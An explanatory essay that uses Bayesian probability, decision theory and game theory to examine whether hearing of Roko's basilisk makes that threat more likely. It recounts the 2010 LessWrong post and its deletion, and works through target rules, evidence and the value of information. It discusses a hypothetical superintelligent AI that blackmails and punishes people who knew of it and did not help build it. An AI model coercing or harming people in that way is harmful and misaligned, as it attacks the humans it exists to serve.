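# Can learning about a hypothetical threat make it more likely? A Bayesian analysis

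## The claim, where it came from, and the probabilities involved

Some imagined threats would apply only to people who have heard of them. The best-known example is Roko's basilisk, a 2010 thought experiment about a future artificial intelligence (AI) that punishes those who knew it might exist and did not help to create it. A basilisk is a legendary serpent that kills with a glance, and here the word means information that harms or endangers whoever takes it in. Retellings often add the claim that merely knowing about the threat makes it more likely.

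People who repeat that claim can mean at least four things by it:

- Hearing of the threat turns the hearer into a possible target. An agent that punishes only people who knew about it will leave alone anyone who never did.
- Hearing of the threat is evidence that it is real. Perhaps people are more apt to discuss such an agent in a world that is going to contain one.
- Hearing of the threat helps to bring it about. Some of those who take the idea seriously might go and build the machine.
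- Hearing of the threat gives a future agent a reason to carry it out. A blackmailer has little use for a threat that never reaches the victim.

These claims need different support, and some can be true while others are false. For example, a law might ban knowingly selling spoiled meat. A butcher who reads a laboratory report showing that his meat is spoiled can then be prosecuted if he keeps selling it, but reading the report doesn't make it more probable that the law exists.

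### Roko's post and its deletion

Roko was a regular contributor to LessWrong, a community blog that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* dates his post to 23 July 2010 and gives its title as "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". The altruists were people who gave money to reduce existential risks, which are risks to humanity's survival or long-term future.

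Roko raised the possibility that a superintelligent AI whose arrival went well might have committed in advance to "punish all potential donors who knew about existential risks" and had not given their entire disposable income to the cause. Roko had in mind a well-meaning system that would follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's term for a hypothetical algorithm that pursues human goals in a way compatible with moral progress. Such a system would aim to exist as early as possible, because people it could have saved die every day, and the prospect of punishment would push donors to give more.

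The later claim seems to come from his next point. A donor might notice the danger and give more to escape it, but Roko wrote that reasoning this way makes the AI "even more likely to want to punish you". According to the LessWrong wiki, he believed that the AI would single out people who had thought about the argument because they would have a better chance of simulating the AI in their minds. His proposed way out, the trick in the title, was to buy a lottery ticket with a firm commitment to donate the winnings, on the theory that quantum mechanics guarantees some branch of reality in which the ticket wins.

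Roko presented all this as a reason not to build such an AI. In comments under the post, quoted in *Roko's basilisk*, he wanted the AI's intended goals changed to "something that can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers". But according to a complaint on the LessWrong wiki, RationalWiki's editors thought for a while that he was promoting Yudkowsky's programme. The idea that he was trying to frighten people into donating has remained part of the story.

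Yudkowsky replied with an angry comment. Within four hours he had deleted the post and all its comments, and he banned the topic from the site. In his deletion notice, he wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers", which he considered sufficient reason to remove it. Roko had mentioned one person at the Singularity Institute, the research organisation behind LessWrong, who had nightmares about the scenario. The ban lasted several years (more than five, by RationalWiki's count).

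Yudkowsky's angry comment also contains a version of the claim. He wrote that distant superintelligences could have a motive to follow through on blackmail only if people thought about them in sufficient detail, and he doubted that anyone knew enough to do so. He later explained that he had never thought Roko's scenario was correct, for reasons based on decision theory, but had feared that some unknown variant might work.

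### How the claim changed in retelling

The ban left outsiders with little information about the affair. A few months after the deletion, somebody added a passage about it to RationalWiki's coverage of LessWrong, describing an idea so horrible that knowing about it "makes it more likely of becoming true in the real world". An earlier version of LessWrong's page *Roko's Basilisk* named a RationalWiki administrator as the writer, but the page's edit history shows that someone later changed this to "an anonymous editor". Roko had suggested that an AI would be more willing to punish a person who reasoned in a certain way. The RationalWiki passage makes the much stronger claim that knowing about the scenario raises the probability that the scenario as a whole comes true.

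The best-known statement of the claim appeared in David Auerbach's 2014 *Slate* article, "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". Auerbach wrote that for a reader committed to timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's theory of rational choice, "thinking about this sort of trade literally makes it more likely to happen". This claim is narrower than RationalWiki's because it applies only to people with a particular view of rational choice. It depends on incentives, since an AI that saw blackmail succeed with such a person would have a reason to use it. In the same passage, Auerbach said that the basilisk was not necessarily likely to materialise and posed no threat to readers who rejected the underlying theories. He therefore gave the AI a low probability while claiming that the probability of blackmail rose for certain readers. These positions are consistent, but the phrase "more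 likely to happen" does not make the distinction clear.

RationalWiki's later article, *Roko's basilisk*, gives another version of the claim, reporting that commenters complained that merely reading the original post had made the future AI more likely to punish them. This complaint is about their own risk of punishment, and someone could make it without changing their estimate of how probable the AI was.

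It is hard to establish how many people believed any of this. The LessWrong wiki's editors maintain that users broadly rejected Roko's argument, and that outlets reporting otherwise have cited only the moderation as evidence. The editors have an interest in that account, and the deletion made it harder for anyone else to check. RationalWiki's editors report that some people suffered serious distress even when they were fairly sure the problem was silly. Both accounts may well be right, since people can be frightened by an idea they consider improbable.

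The target changed along with the claim. Roko's targets were potential donors who knew about existential risks and did not give everything. IFLScience's *Roko's Basilisk* quotes his sentence about donors, then immediately gives the version most people now know, in which the AI may punish anyone who knew about it and failed to help. The two groups only partly overlap. A donor who had worried about existential risks for years was in Roko's target group before he published the post, and reading it could at most make that donor's position worse. In the popular version, knowing about the AI exposes a person to the threat, so the targets also include someone who read the story in a magazine and has no savings or interest in the subject.

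### Credence, evidence and expected value

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). It is distinct from how likely the event is in the world. Two people can hold different credences about the same coin toss, and neither credence affects how the coin lands. Some months after the deletion, Roko wrote that he wished he had never learned about these ideas, and gave the probability of harm as "More like 1/500 type numbers", which is a credence of about 0.002.

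A conditional probability is the probability of one proposition on the supposition that another is true. In symbols, for a proposition X and some evidence E:

P(X given E) = P(X and E) / P(E)

A Bayesian, in the sense used here, is someone whose credences obey the rules of probability and who responds to new evidence by adopting the credences that were previously conditional on it. Bayes' theorem shows how to calculate them. Its most convenient form uses odds, the probability that a proposition is true divided by the probability that it is false:

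P(X given E) / P(not-X given E) = [P(X) / P(not-X)] × [P(E given X) / P(E given not-X)]

The first bracket on the right holds the odds before the evidence. The second holds the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the proposition is true divided by its probability if the proposition is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, however vivid or alarming the evidence is.

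Suppose a shopkeeper at home one evening gets a phone alert that the smoke alarm in her shop has gone off. The numbers here are invented. Her credence in a fire on any given evening is 1 in 1,000, so the odds are 1 to 999. If there is a fire, the alarm sounds with probability 0.95. If there is none, dust or a failing battery still sets it off with probability 0.01. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.01 = 95, so the new odds are 95 to 999, and her credence in a fire should rise to 95 / 1,094, or about 0.087. Counting evenings gives the same answer. In 100,000 evenings she would expect 100 fires, 95 of which set off the alarm, and 999 false alarms on the other 99,900 evenings, so 95 of the 1,094 alarms would be for real fires. The alert makes her credence in a fire almost ninety times as high, but she should still think it more than 90% likely that there is no fire.

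Whether she should go and check also depends on the stakes. The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose an unattended fire would cost her £20,000, and a £30 taxi to the shop would let her prevent the damage. The expected loss from staying at home is £20 on an ordinary evening, which is less than the fare, but rises to about £1,700 after the alarm, which makes the trip worthwhile.

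The same arithmetic explains why a credence of 1 in 500 could trouble Roko. He was multiplying it by a harm he thought was enormous, which is also why the argument is compared to Pascal's wager. For someone worried about punishment, the relevant probability is that of being punished, which differs from the probability that the punishing agent will exist.

### Three probabilities

In this report, the "threat-maker" is the hypothetical agent that would carry out the threat, and the "target rule" is the part of a model that specifies whom the agent would harm. The rule might cover everyone, only people who are aware of the threat, or only those who are aware and refuse to help.

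- H is the hypothesis that a threat-maker with a stated target rule exists or will exist.
- A is the fact that a particular person, the hearer, has become aware of the idea of the threat.
- D is the event that the threat-maker carries out the threat on the hearer.

P(H given A) is the probability that such a threat-maker exists or will exist, given that the hearer has become aware of the idea. It differs from P(H), the probability of the hypothesis without considering that fact, only if awareness of the idea is more or less common in worlds with a threat-maker than in worlds without one.

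How probable is it that the hearer suffers the threatened harm, in light of the same fact? That is P(D given A). Since no one can suffer at the hands of a threat-maker that never exists, it breaks into two factors:

P(D given A) = P(H given A) × P(D given H and A)

The second factor, the probability that an existing threat-maker would harm this aware hearer, can change while the first stays the same. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the probability of H is 1 in 10,000 whether or not the hearer is aware, and that the threat-maker would harm an aware hearer half the time but would never harm an unaware one. The probability of harm is then 1 in 20,000 for the aware hearer and zero for the unaware one. Awareness has made harm more probable without giving the hearer any evidence about whether the threat-maker is real.

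The third probability is that of a threat-maker existing if an outside intervention makes someone aware of the idea. For example, an experimenter might pick names at random from a telephone directory and read each person a summary of Roko's post. In causal inference, the branch of statistics that separates causes from correlations, this probability is written P(H given do(A)), where "do" marks something that an intervention has brought about. Because the random choice doesn't depend on whether a threat-maker will ever exist, becoming aware in this way is no evidence that one will or won't. If P(H given do(A)) is still higher than the probability would have been had the experimenter left the person alone, then telling the person must have helped to produce the threat-maker.

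The shopkeeper's alarm illustrates the difference between evidence and intervention. When it goes off by itself, her credence in a fire should rise from 0.001 to about 0.087. If she knows the same sound came from an assistant pressing the test button at a randomly chosen hour, her credence should stay at 0.001, because pressing the button does not start fires.

The table below relates the four readings of the claim to these probabilities. Each row takes one reading by itself and compares a person who knows about the threat with an otherwise similar person who doesn't.

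| If hearing of the threat... | P(H given A) | P(D given A) | P(H given do(A)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| makes the hearer a possible target | no change | rises | no change |
| is evidence that the threat is real | rises | rises, if the hearer can be a target | no change |
| helps to cause the threat-maker | rises | rises, if the hearer can be a target | rises |
| gives a future agent a reason to act | depends on H | rises | depends on H |

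The last row depends on how much H already specifies. If H specifies an agent that has adopted its target rule whether or not people think about it, then a reason to act can only make that agent more willing to carry out the threat, so only D becomes more probable. If future agents would adopt such a rule only because people had been thinking about it, then awareness also helps determine whether any agent fits H, so the probability of H rises too, even under an intervention.

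## Who counts as a target

How much a person's risk rises when they hear of a threat depends on the rule for who counts as a target. The model below varies only that rule and uses invented numbers.

### Four target rules

Suppose the probability of H is 0.001. If the threat-maker exists, it harms each of its targets with probability 0.1 and harms no one else. One person in a hundred is aware of the idea, whether or not H is true, so a population of one million has 10,000 aware people and 990,000 unaware ones. Each rule for choosing targets gives a different version of H, and the model assigns a probability of 0.001 to whichever version is under discussion.

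If the rule covers everyone, each person's risk is 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000, and hearing of the threat does not change it.

If the rule covers only the aware, an aware person still faces a risk of 0.0001, while an unaware person faces none. An insurer who didn't know whether a customer had heard of the threat would put that customer's risk at 0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.000001, or 1 in a million. Aware people are no worse off than under the first rule, only worse off than unaware people.

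The rule could also cover only people who don't know about the threat, in which case learning of it removes the risk. Some telephone frauds come close to this, since they work on people who have never heard of them and fail on nearly everyone else.

Under the last rule, the threat-maker harms people who are aware and refuse to do what it wants. Suppose 90% of aware people refuse. A refuser's risk is 0.0001, and someone who complies has none. An outsider would estimate the risk for an aware person who has not yet decided as 0.9 × 0.0001 = 0.00009.

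| Targets | Risk if aware | Risk if unaware | Risk if status unknown | P(H given A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Only the aware | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |
| Only the unaware | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.000099 | 0.001 |
| The aware who refuse | 0.0001 if refusing, 0 if complying | 0 | 0.0000009 | 0.001 |

The last column stays the same because awareness is equally common with and without a threat-maker. The likelihood ratio is 0.01 / 0.01 = 1, so the odds on H remain 1 to 999. Counting people gives the same result. If there are a thousand worlds, each with a million people of whom 10,000 are aware, and one world will contain a threat-maker, then one in a thousand aware people lives in that world. The same is true of unaware people. The model assumes that awareness is independent of whether there will be a threat-maker, which may or may not hold for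 real ideas about real dangers.

A hearer will rarely know which rule applies. Suppose she splits the 0.001 between three rules, with 0.0006 for a threat-maker that targets everyone, 0.0003 for one that targets only the aware and 0.0001 for one that targets only the unaware. Before she heard of the threat, her risk was (0.0006 + 0.0001) × 0.1 = 0.00007. Afterwards it is (0.0006 + 0.0003) × 0.1 = 0.00009. If she swapped the last two probabilities, hearing of the threat would lower her risk by the same amount. The "everyone" rule adds equally to both totals, so the direction of the change depends only on which of the other two rules is more probable.

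In some retellings, awareness affects how severe the punishment is. IFLScience's *Roko's basilisk* says Roko suggested that the AI may punish people who knew about it more severely than people who did not. If it harmed both groups with the same probability, hearing of it would leave P(D given A) at 0.0001, just as under the "everyone" rule. An aware person would expect to lose more because the harm would be worse, but even the punishment would be no more likely to happen.

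The model also treats awareness as yes-or-no, although a threat-maker could require any level of knowledge. If the target rule required the detailed knowledge that Yudkowsky doubted anyone had, and he was right, the aware share would be zero, and someone who had read a magazine article about the threat would be as safe as someone who hadn't. A rule that also covered simulated copies of aware people would widen the set of targets.

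### A fixed number of victims

So far, each target's risk has not depended on the number of other targets. But a threat-maker might be able to harm only a limited number of people. Suppose it would pick exactly 1,000 victims at random from all aware people. If there are 10,000 aware people, each has a 0.1 chance of being picked if the threat-maker exists, which matches the earlier model.

If one more person hears of the threat, everyone's chance of being picked becomes 1,000 / 10,001, or about 0.09999. The risk to each of the original 10,000 falls by about 0.00001, and these reductions add up to exactly the newcomer's risk. The table compares the two models as awareness spreads.

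| Number aware | Risk to each, fixed rate | Expected victims if H, fixed rate | Risk to each, fixed number | Victims if H, fixed number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 1,000 | 0.0001 | 1,000 |
| 20,000 | 0.0001 | 2,000 | 0.00005 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 100,000 | 0.000001 | 1,000 |

If the threat-maker harms people who know of the threat at a fixed rate, sharing the idea raises the expected number of victims without making the person who shares it safer. If the number of victims is fixed instead, sharing moves risk from one person to another, so a selfish hearer has a reason to talk. Suppose the threat-maker will harm 1,000 of the 10,000 people who are aware. Someone who told a thousand strangers would cut her own chance of being picked from 0.1 to about 0.091, and raise each stranger's chance from zero to the same figure. But if only 500 people were aware, the threat-maker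 would harm all of them, and each new hearer would be one more victim without making anyone else safer.

Neither model is clearly the better guess. Punishing people takes resources, which is a reason to expect some limit on how many an agent can punish. But a low limit would work against an agent that wanted its threat to influence people. If it threatened a million people but could harm only 1,000, each of them would have little reason to obey.

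### Knowing too much

Knowledge sometimes creates liability. In *Information Hazards*, a catalogue of the ways true information can do harm, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defines a "knowing-too-much hazard" as one where possessing some information "makes us a potential target or object of dislike".

His fullest example concerns Nadezhda Alliluyeva, Stalin's second wife, who died in 1932, apparently by suicide, after a quarrel with her husband. Officials attributed her death to appendicitis. This put the people who had found the body and knew the real cause in grave danger, under something like the "only the aware" rule. A court later sentenced to death two doctors who had declined to sign the false certificate, in a trial supposedly about other matters. They fit the rule about people who are aware and refuse. The discovery did not make Stalin's government any more probable in either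 case, since it was already in power.

Bostrom also mentions the witch hunts of early modern Europe, in which alleged knowledge of the occult or of birth control may have put a woman in more danger, and the Khmer Rouge's plan to exterminate Cambodia's intellectual class. These examples are looser, and Bostrom cautions that large historical episodes have several causes, of which dangerous knowledge is at most one.

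The model leaves out mistakes about who is aware, a possibility suggested by the word "alleged" in the first of these. A persecutor has to infer what people know from signs that can mislead. Suppose the threat-maker targets only the aware, but recognises just 80% of them and mistakes 5% of unaware people for aware ones. In the population of one million, it would target 8,000 aware people and 49,500 unaware people, so about 86% of its victims would never have heard of it. An aware person's risk would be 0.00008 and an unaware person's 0.000005. Hearing of the threat would still make harm sixteen times as probable, but ignorance would no longer give complete protection.

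These cases are good evidence that the mechanism exists, but they don't help to estimate P(H), because the persecutors in each case already existed. They also differ from the basilisk in what the endangered people knew. Alliluyeva's doctors knew a fact, whereas a person can know the idea of a threat-maker that will never exist, in which case nobody can punish him for knowing it.

### The missionary's problem

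Christian thinkers have long asked a similar question about people who die without having heard the doctrine by which God is supposed to judge them. Annie Dillard's *Pilgrim at Tinker Creek* contains a well-known version, which QuotesLyfe reproduces. A man Dillard calls an "Eskimo" asks a priest whether he would have gone to hell if he had not known about God and sin. The priest says no, and the man asks, "Then why did you tell me?"

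Under the priest's target rule, only people who are aware of the threat are liable. His visit doesn't affect whether God exists, but if he is right about the rule, it has exposed his listener to a new danger. The objection depends on that rule. In Notre Dame Magazine's *Saving grace*, the essayist remembers asking, at about eight years old, why it was fair for God to condemn people in Africa who never had a chance to hear of Jesus. The child was assuming that ignorance is no excuse, and on that assumption a missionary offers the only way to avoid condemnation. Christianity Today's *Encyclopedia of Theological Ignorance* (1999) leaves the matter open. It lists the fate of people who never heard among the things its writer does not understand, and relies on Bishop Ambrose's deathbed reply, "We have a good Master."

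A missionary who was unsure which rule applied could still work out whether to speak. Suppose that 30% of those who hear the doctrine accept it and escape condemnation. Telling someone then raises the chance of condemnation from 0 to 0.7 under the priest's rule, and lowers it from 1 to 0.7 under the child's. If the missionary assigns probability w to the priest's rule and 1 − w to the child's, the chance of condemnation is 1 − w for a person left in ignorance and 0.7 for a person told. Telling people therefore raises their chance of condemnation if w is above 0.3, the share of hearers who accept. A more persuasive missionary would need to be more confident in the priest's rule before silence was the better choice.

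This calculation includes only condemnation, and few missionaries would accept that as a description of their purpose. It explains why the anecdote works as a joke about the priest, but we can conclude little from it about missions in general.

### Threats that do not get through

One reason a threat-maker might spare people who are unaware of a threat is that it cannot influence them. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and threats, writes in *The Art of Commitment* that a threat cannot work on someone who "cannot hear you, or cannot understand you, or cannot control himself". He recalls how British and American diplomats tried to explain to Mohammad Mossadegh, Iran's leader in the early 1950s, what would happen to his country if he remained obstinate in the dispute over the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company. They apparently could not tell whether he understood them, and Schelling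 compares this to threatening a puppy.

Bostrom makes the same observation about blackmail, which cannot take place while the target is unaware of it. In a LessWrong discussion of Schelling's ideas, *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, one writer describes using this against a former partner who was harassing him with threats. He blocked her calls and emails, spent a lot of time away from home, and pretended not to have received any message that still reached him. He reports that it worked, though this is one person's recollection. Some of the threats had reached him, but he was protected because she could not tell that they had.

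The point applies only to agents that use punishment to influence people. An agent acting from hatred or a wish for retribution might harm people who are unaware of the threat as readily as those who know about it. Schelling's other two conditions narrow the set of targets further. The threat also can't influence a person who has heard of the basilisk but misunderstands what it wants, or who has no money or skill to offer. An agent that punished purely for influence would therefore have fewer targets than the popular version of the story suggests. Schelling's observation does not settle the harder question of whether such an agent would have any reason to carry out the punishment.

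Roko's scenario also differs from ordinary threats because the message comes from people who repeat the story, not from the threat-maker. The diplomats in Schelling's example were trying to get through on behalf of their own governments, but a person who explains the basilisk to a friend delivers a threat for an agent that has never asked for it and may never exist.

### Free information and Good's theorem

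All this conflicts with a familiar piece of advice, to find out what you can before you decide. The statistician I. J. Good gave the advice a proof in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea further back, to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. According to Good's theorem, a rational person who can get relevant information for free before choosing never lowers her expected utility by getting it. (Utility is a numerical measure of how much she values an outcome.)

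Suppose she can choose one of several acts, a, either at once or after learning which of several answers, E, is true. The theorem is then

sum over E of [P(E) × max over a of EU(a given E)] ≥ max over a of [sum over E of P(E) × EU(a given E)]

where EU(a given E) is the expected utility of act a once she has learned E. On the left she looks first and picks the best act for each answer. On the right she picks a single act to cover every answer. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this with tax policy. A government that can choose the best tax regime for each state separately will do at least as well, by its own measure, as one that must apply a single regime to the whole country, because it can always choose the same regime everywhere. In the same way, whichever act is best without the information is still available after every answer.

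The proof needs several assumptions:

- The person maximises expected utility, both now and after she has looked.
- She updates her credences by conditioning on what she learns, and knows in advance that she will.
- Looking is free in every respect, including time and lost opportunities.
- Exactly one of the possible answers is true, and looking tells her which.
- Knowing the answer does not in itself change how much an act is worth to her.
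- Looking does not affect any event on which the success of her acts depends, although it may change her beliefs about those events.

Most of these can fail in ways that have nothing to do with threats. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock whose hand points in one of 60 directions, numbered from 0, which an observer can read only to within one place on either side. If the hand is at 53, she can tell only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those numbers are even, so she will pay 60 cents for a bet that wins a dollar if the number is even, and lose. When the number is even, two of the three possibilities are odd, so she will turn down a bet she would have won. She would therefore do better not to look. This works only if she cannot tell exactly what evidence she has received, which some philosophers dispute. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives a more everyday example, in which a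 reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography can first find out for free who the villain is, which would spoil the novel.

The last assumption fails when other people treat the informed differently. Suppose an employee is deciding whether to stay at her firm or take another job. She puts the probability that the firm will go bankrupt at 0.2. Compared with the other job, staying is worth £10,000 more if the firm survives and £20,000 less if it doesn't. Without further information she should stay, with an expected gain of 0.8 × £10,000 − 0.2 × £20,000 = £4,000. A folder in the next office contains conclusive evidence of whether the firm will survive. In line with Good's theorem, reading it would raise her expected gain to £8,000, because she could stay if the news is good and leave if it is bad.

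Now suppose the owner keeps a record of who opens the folder and, with probability 0.1, will retaliate against a reader in a way that costs her £50,000. Reading it now brings an expected loss of £5,000, which reduces her expected gain to £3,000, so she is better off not looking. The folder is as accurate as before and the firm is no more likely to fail, but looking raises the probability of retaliation from zero to 0.1.

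One can defend Good's theorem by arguing that the folder was never free to read. Wheeler describes this as the usual Bayesian reply, which holds that every supposed exception involves a hidden cost of learning. Treating the expected £5,000 as the cost of reading gives the same answer in the employee's case, because the owner retaliates whether she stays or leaves. But if the rule targets only people who are aware and refuse, reading has no single cost, because the penalty depends on what the reader does next. The reply is a fair defence of Good's mathematics, but it offers no reassurance to someone deciding whether to open the folder.

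Game theorists have studied this kind of reversal in detail. In *Value of information in noncooperative games*, Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014) illustrate it with two manufacturers of the same product, each deciding how much to make. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the price in pounds is 12 minus the total number of units made and that production costs nothing. If the firms choose at the same time, each makes 4 units and earns £16. If the second firm can see the first firm's output before choosing, and the first firm knows this, the first firm makes 6. The second firm's best response is then 3, so the first firm earns £18 and the second earns £9, which is £7 less than it earned without the extra information.

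The second firm earns less because the first knows that its rival will be watching. If the second firm could look in secret, the first would still make 4 units, and the second would still earn £16. A reader would be in a similar position if a threat-maker punished only people who knew about the threat but could not tell that the reader knew.

The example is not unusual. In *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, Bassan, Gossner and Zamir (1997) show that information in a game can help both players, help only the player who receives it, help only the player who doesn't, or hurt both. They exempt only zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, and only under certain conditions. Threats are generally not zero-sum, because carrying one out tends to harm both sides.

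Whether someone benefits from learning of a threat therefore depends on the target rule as well as on what she can do about the threat. Suppose a target faces the earlier risk of 0.0001 of a harm equivalent to losing £1,000,000, which is an expected loss of £100. Suppose also that complying costs £30 and removes the risk, ignoring the possibility that another threat-maker punishes compliance. If the threat-maker targets everyone who fails to help, whether or not they have heard of it, someone who has not heard has an expected loss of £100. Hearing lets her pay £30 instead, which makes her £70 better off. If it targets only people who have heard and refuse, someone who has not heard has no expected loss. Hearing forces her to choose between paying £30 and an expected loss of £100, so she is £30 worse off even if she complies. P(H) is 0.001 under both rules.

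## When having heard the idea is evidence that the threat is real

In the target-rule model, awareness of a threat is equally common with and without a threat-maker, but this may not be true of real ideas. If it isn't, hearing the idea is evidence for H when P(A given H) is greater than P(A given not-H), and evidence against H when it is smaller.

### Extortion letters and stories about the future

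Suppose a householder receives a letter, addressed to her by name, that demands £2,000 and threatens to burn down her garage. The probabilities here are invented. Before the letter came, her credence that someone was planning to extort money from her was 1 in 10,000. An extortionist would send such a letter with probability 0.5. If there were no extortionist, a prankster would send one with probability 0.0001. The letter is strong evidence because it is 5,000 times as likely to arrive if there is an extortionist as if there isn't. This likelihood ratio raises her odds from 1:9,999 to 5,000:9,999, which is a credence of about one third.

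The basilisk story, by contrast, comes from people, not from the AI it describes, and nothing the AI might do later can change what a magazine printed in 2014. Any correlation between hearing the story and the AI's later existence therefore needs another explanation. Hearing the story might help bring the AI about, or the hearer might be one of many copies the AI is simulating. If neither is true, an earlier common cause must affect both whether someone hears the story and whether the AI comes to exist.

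Wide interest in a technology could be such a cause, because it leads people to talk more about what might go wrong with the technology and leads more of them to work on building it. Someone who hears about a machine that punishes its opponents would then be slightly more likely to live in a world that will contain one.

A common cause could also make hearing of a danger evidence against it. A society that worries about a technology may talk a lot about its dangers and also take precautions against them. Hearing of a danger would then be weak evidence that one lives in a careful society, where the danger is less likely to occur. It isn't obvious which effect would be stronger for an idea like the basilisk, so even the direction of the update is uncertain.

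### The size of the update

Suppose that interest in the technology does make hearing and the threat-maker go together. Let P(H) be 0.001, P(A given H) be 0.012 and P(A given not-H) be 0.010, all invented numbers. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, and the new credence is

P(A) = 0.001 × 0.012 + 0.999 × 0.010 = 0.010002

P(H given A) = 0.000012 / 0.010002 ≈ 0.0012

Counting people gives the same answer. In a thousand worlds of a million people each, the one world with a threat-maker has 12,000 aware people, and the other 999 have 10,000 each. About 12 in every 10,000 aware people therefore live in the world with the threat-maker. Hearing of the threat raises the probability that it is real from 10 in 10,000 to about 12 in 10,000, which is a 20% relative increase but a small absolute one.

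If hearing raises the probability of H, not hearing must lower it:

P(H given not-A) = 0.001 × 0.988 / 0.989998 ≈ 0.000998

This fall is tiny because most people haven't heard of the threat in either kind of world. The rise is about 99 times as large as the fall, but not hearing is about 99 times as common as hearing, so the two cancel. Weighting each credence by how probable it is returns the original figure:

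0.010002 × 0.0012 + 0.989998 × 0.000998 ≈ 0.001

The lower figure might be the credence of an outsider who has already considered H, asks a randomly chosen stranger whether she has heard of the threat, and learns that she hasn't. The stranger couldn't lower her own credence in H, because she has never considered H and so has none.

The same balance holds for any evidence, since P(H) equals P(A) × P(H given A) + P(not-A) × P(H given not-A). Before a Bayesian looks at the evidence, the credence she expects to have afterward equals the one she has now. Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* illustrates this rule mainly with an example from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. The accusers took a wicked life as proof of guilt, but they also took a virtuous life as proof, reasoning that witches pretend to be good.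 They counted both fear and calm in prison as proof too. Under the rule, if a virtuous life were evidence of witchcraft, a wicked one would have to be evidence of innocence.

A believer in the basilisk might take the deletion of Roko's post as a sign that the idea was dangerous. If he would also have taken a decision to leave it online as a sign that experts could find no answer to it, he would be making the accusers' mistake of counting either outcome as evidence for the threat.

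### When the common cause is already known

The numbers above could come from the following model, in which interest in the technology is equally likely to be high or low. At either level, hearing of the threat is independent of whether there will be a threat-maker.

| Interest in the technology | Probability | Probability of H | Probability of hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.5 | 0.0015 | 0.014 |
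| Low | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.006 |

Overall, the probability of H is 0.001. Three quarters of the worlds with a threat-maker have high interest, so P(A given H) is 0.75 × 0.014 + 0.25 × 0.006 = 0.012. P(A given not-H) is 0.009998, or about 0.010.

When a person who doesn't know how much interest there is hears of the threat, her credence that interest is high rises from 0.5 to 0.7. Her credence in H becomes 0.7 × 0.0015 + 0.3 × 0.0005 = 0.0012, as before. The increase in her credence in H comes entirely from what she has learned about interest.

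Now suppose she follows the industry closely and already knows that interest is high. Her credence in H is 0.0015 both before and after she hears of the threat, because the likelihood ratio is 0.014 / 0.014 = 1. In causal inference terms, the common cause (high interest) "screens off" the threat-maker from her hearing of the threat. She is more worried than the person who knew nothing about the industry, but hearing the story hasn't added to her worry.

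Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, gives a more everyday example. Jacob flips a coin many times to estimate how often it lands heads. His dog sometimes barks when she sees heads, but this time she doesn't bark. If Jacob had been out of the room, her silence would suggest that there were few heads. But he counted the heads himself. Suppose there were four, and the dog stays quiet at each with probability 0.5. The probability that she never barks is then 1/16, whether the coin is fair or heavily biased, so her silence adds nothing to what he knows about the coin.

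Few people know the common cause as precisely as Jacob knows his count, so they may still update slightly when they hear of the threat. If the woman in the earlier example were only 90% sure that interest was high, her credence in H would start at 0.0014 and rise to about 0.00145 when she heard of the threat. This increase is about a quarter of what it would be for someone who knew nothing about the level of interest.

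### How the message arrived

Calculations like these go wrong if they leave out how the message reached the hearer. The standard example is the Monty Hall puzzle. There is a car behind one of three doors and a goat behind each of the others. A contestant chooses door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to show a goat and offers the contestant door 2 instead. Seeing the goat isn't enough to conclude that the car is equally likely to be behind door 1 or door 2, because the probabilities also depend on how the host chose which door to open.

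Suppose the host always opens one of the other two doors to show a goat, and picks at random if both have goats. He will open door 3 half the time if the car is behind door 1, but every time if it is behind door 2. The likelihood ratio favours door 2 by 2 to 1, so the contestant should switch, and will win two times out of three.

If the host had opened one of the other two doors at random, without knowing where the car was, he would have shown a goat behind door 3 half the time whether the car was behind door 1 or door 2. Those two doors would then be equally likely to hide the car. The contestant sees a goat behind door 3 in both versions, so the odds differ only because the host follows a different rule for choosing a door.

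Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, attribute the tempting answer to working in a "naive" space of possibilities, which lists where the car could be but leaves out what the host would have done in each case. They discuss a condition for when this shortcut is safe, which statisticians call coarsening at random. The report a person receives must have been equally probable in every situation consistent with it. This condition always holds if no two possible reports could be true together, but Grünwald and Halpern show that it seldom holds when the reports overlap. "There is a goat behind door 2" and "There is a goat behind door 3" overlap, because both are true whenever the car is behind door 1.

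People usually hear about a threat without asking, which complicates matters further. *One game show, two boys, two aces, three prisoners* (Neufeld and Finnestad, 2021) discusses a card puzzle of this kind from a 1985 article by the statistician Glenn Shafer. A dealer has four cards, the ace and two of hearts and the ace and two of spades, and deals two to a colleague. The chance that the colleague has both aces is 1/6. The dealer asks whether she has an ace, and she says yes, which rules out one of the six possible hands and raises the chance to 1/5. She then adds, without being asked, that she has the ace of hearts.

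The effect of this remark depends on when she would make it. If she would mention the ace of hearts whenever she had it, three hands remain equally likely, and the chance that she has both aces rises to 1/3. If she always names an ace she holds, and picks one at random when she has both, the chance stays at 1/5. If she would mention the ace of hearts only when she had both aces, she certainly has both.

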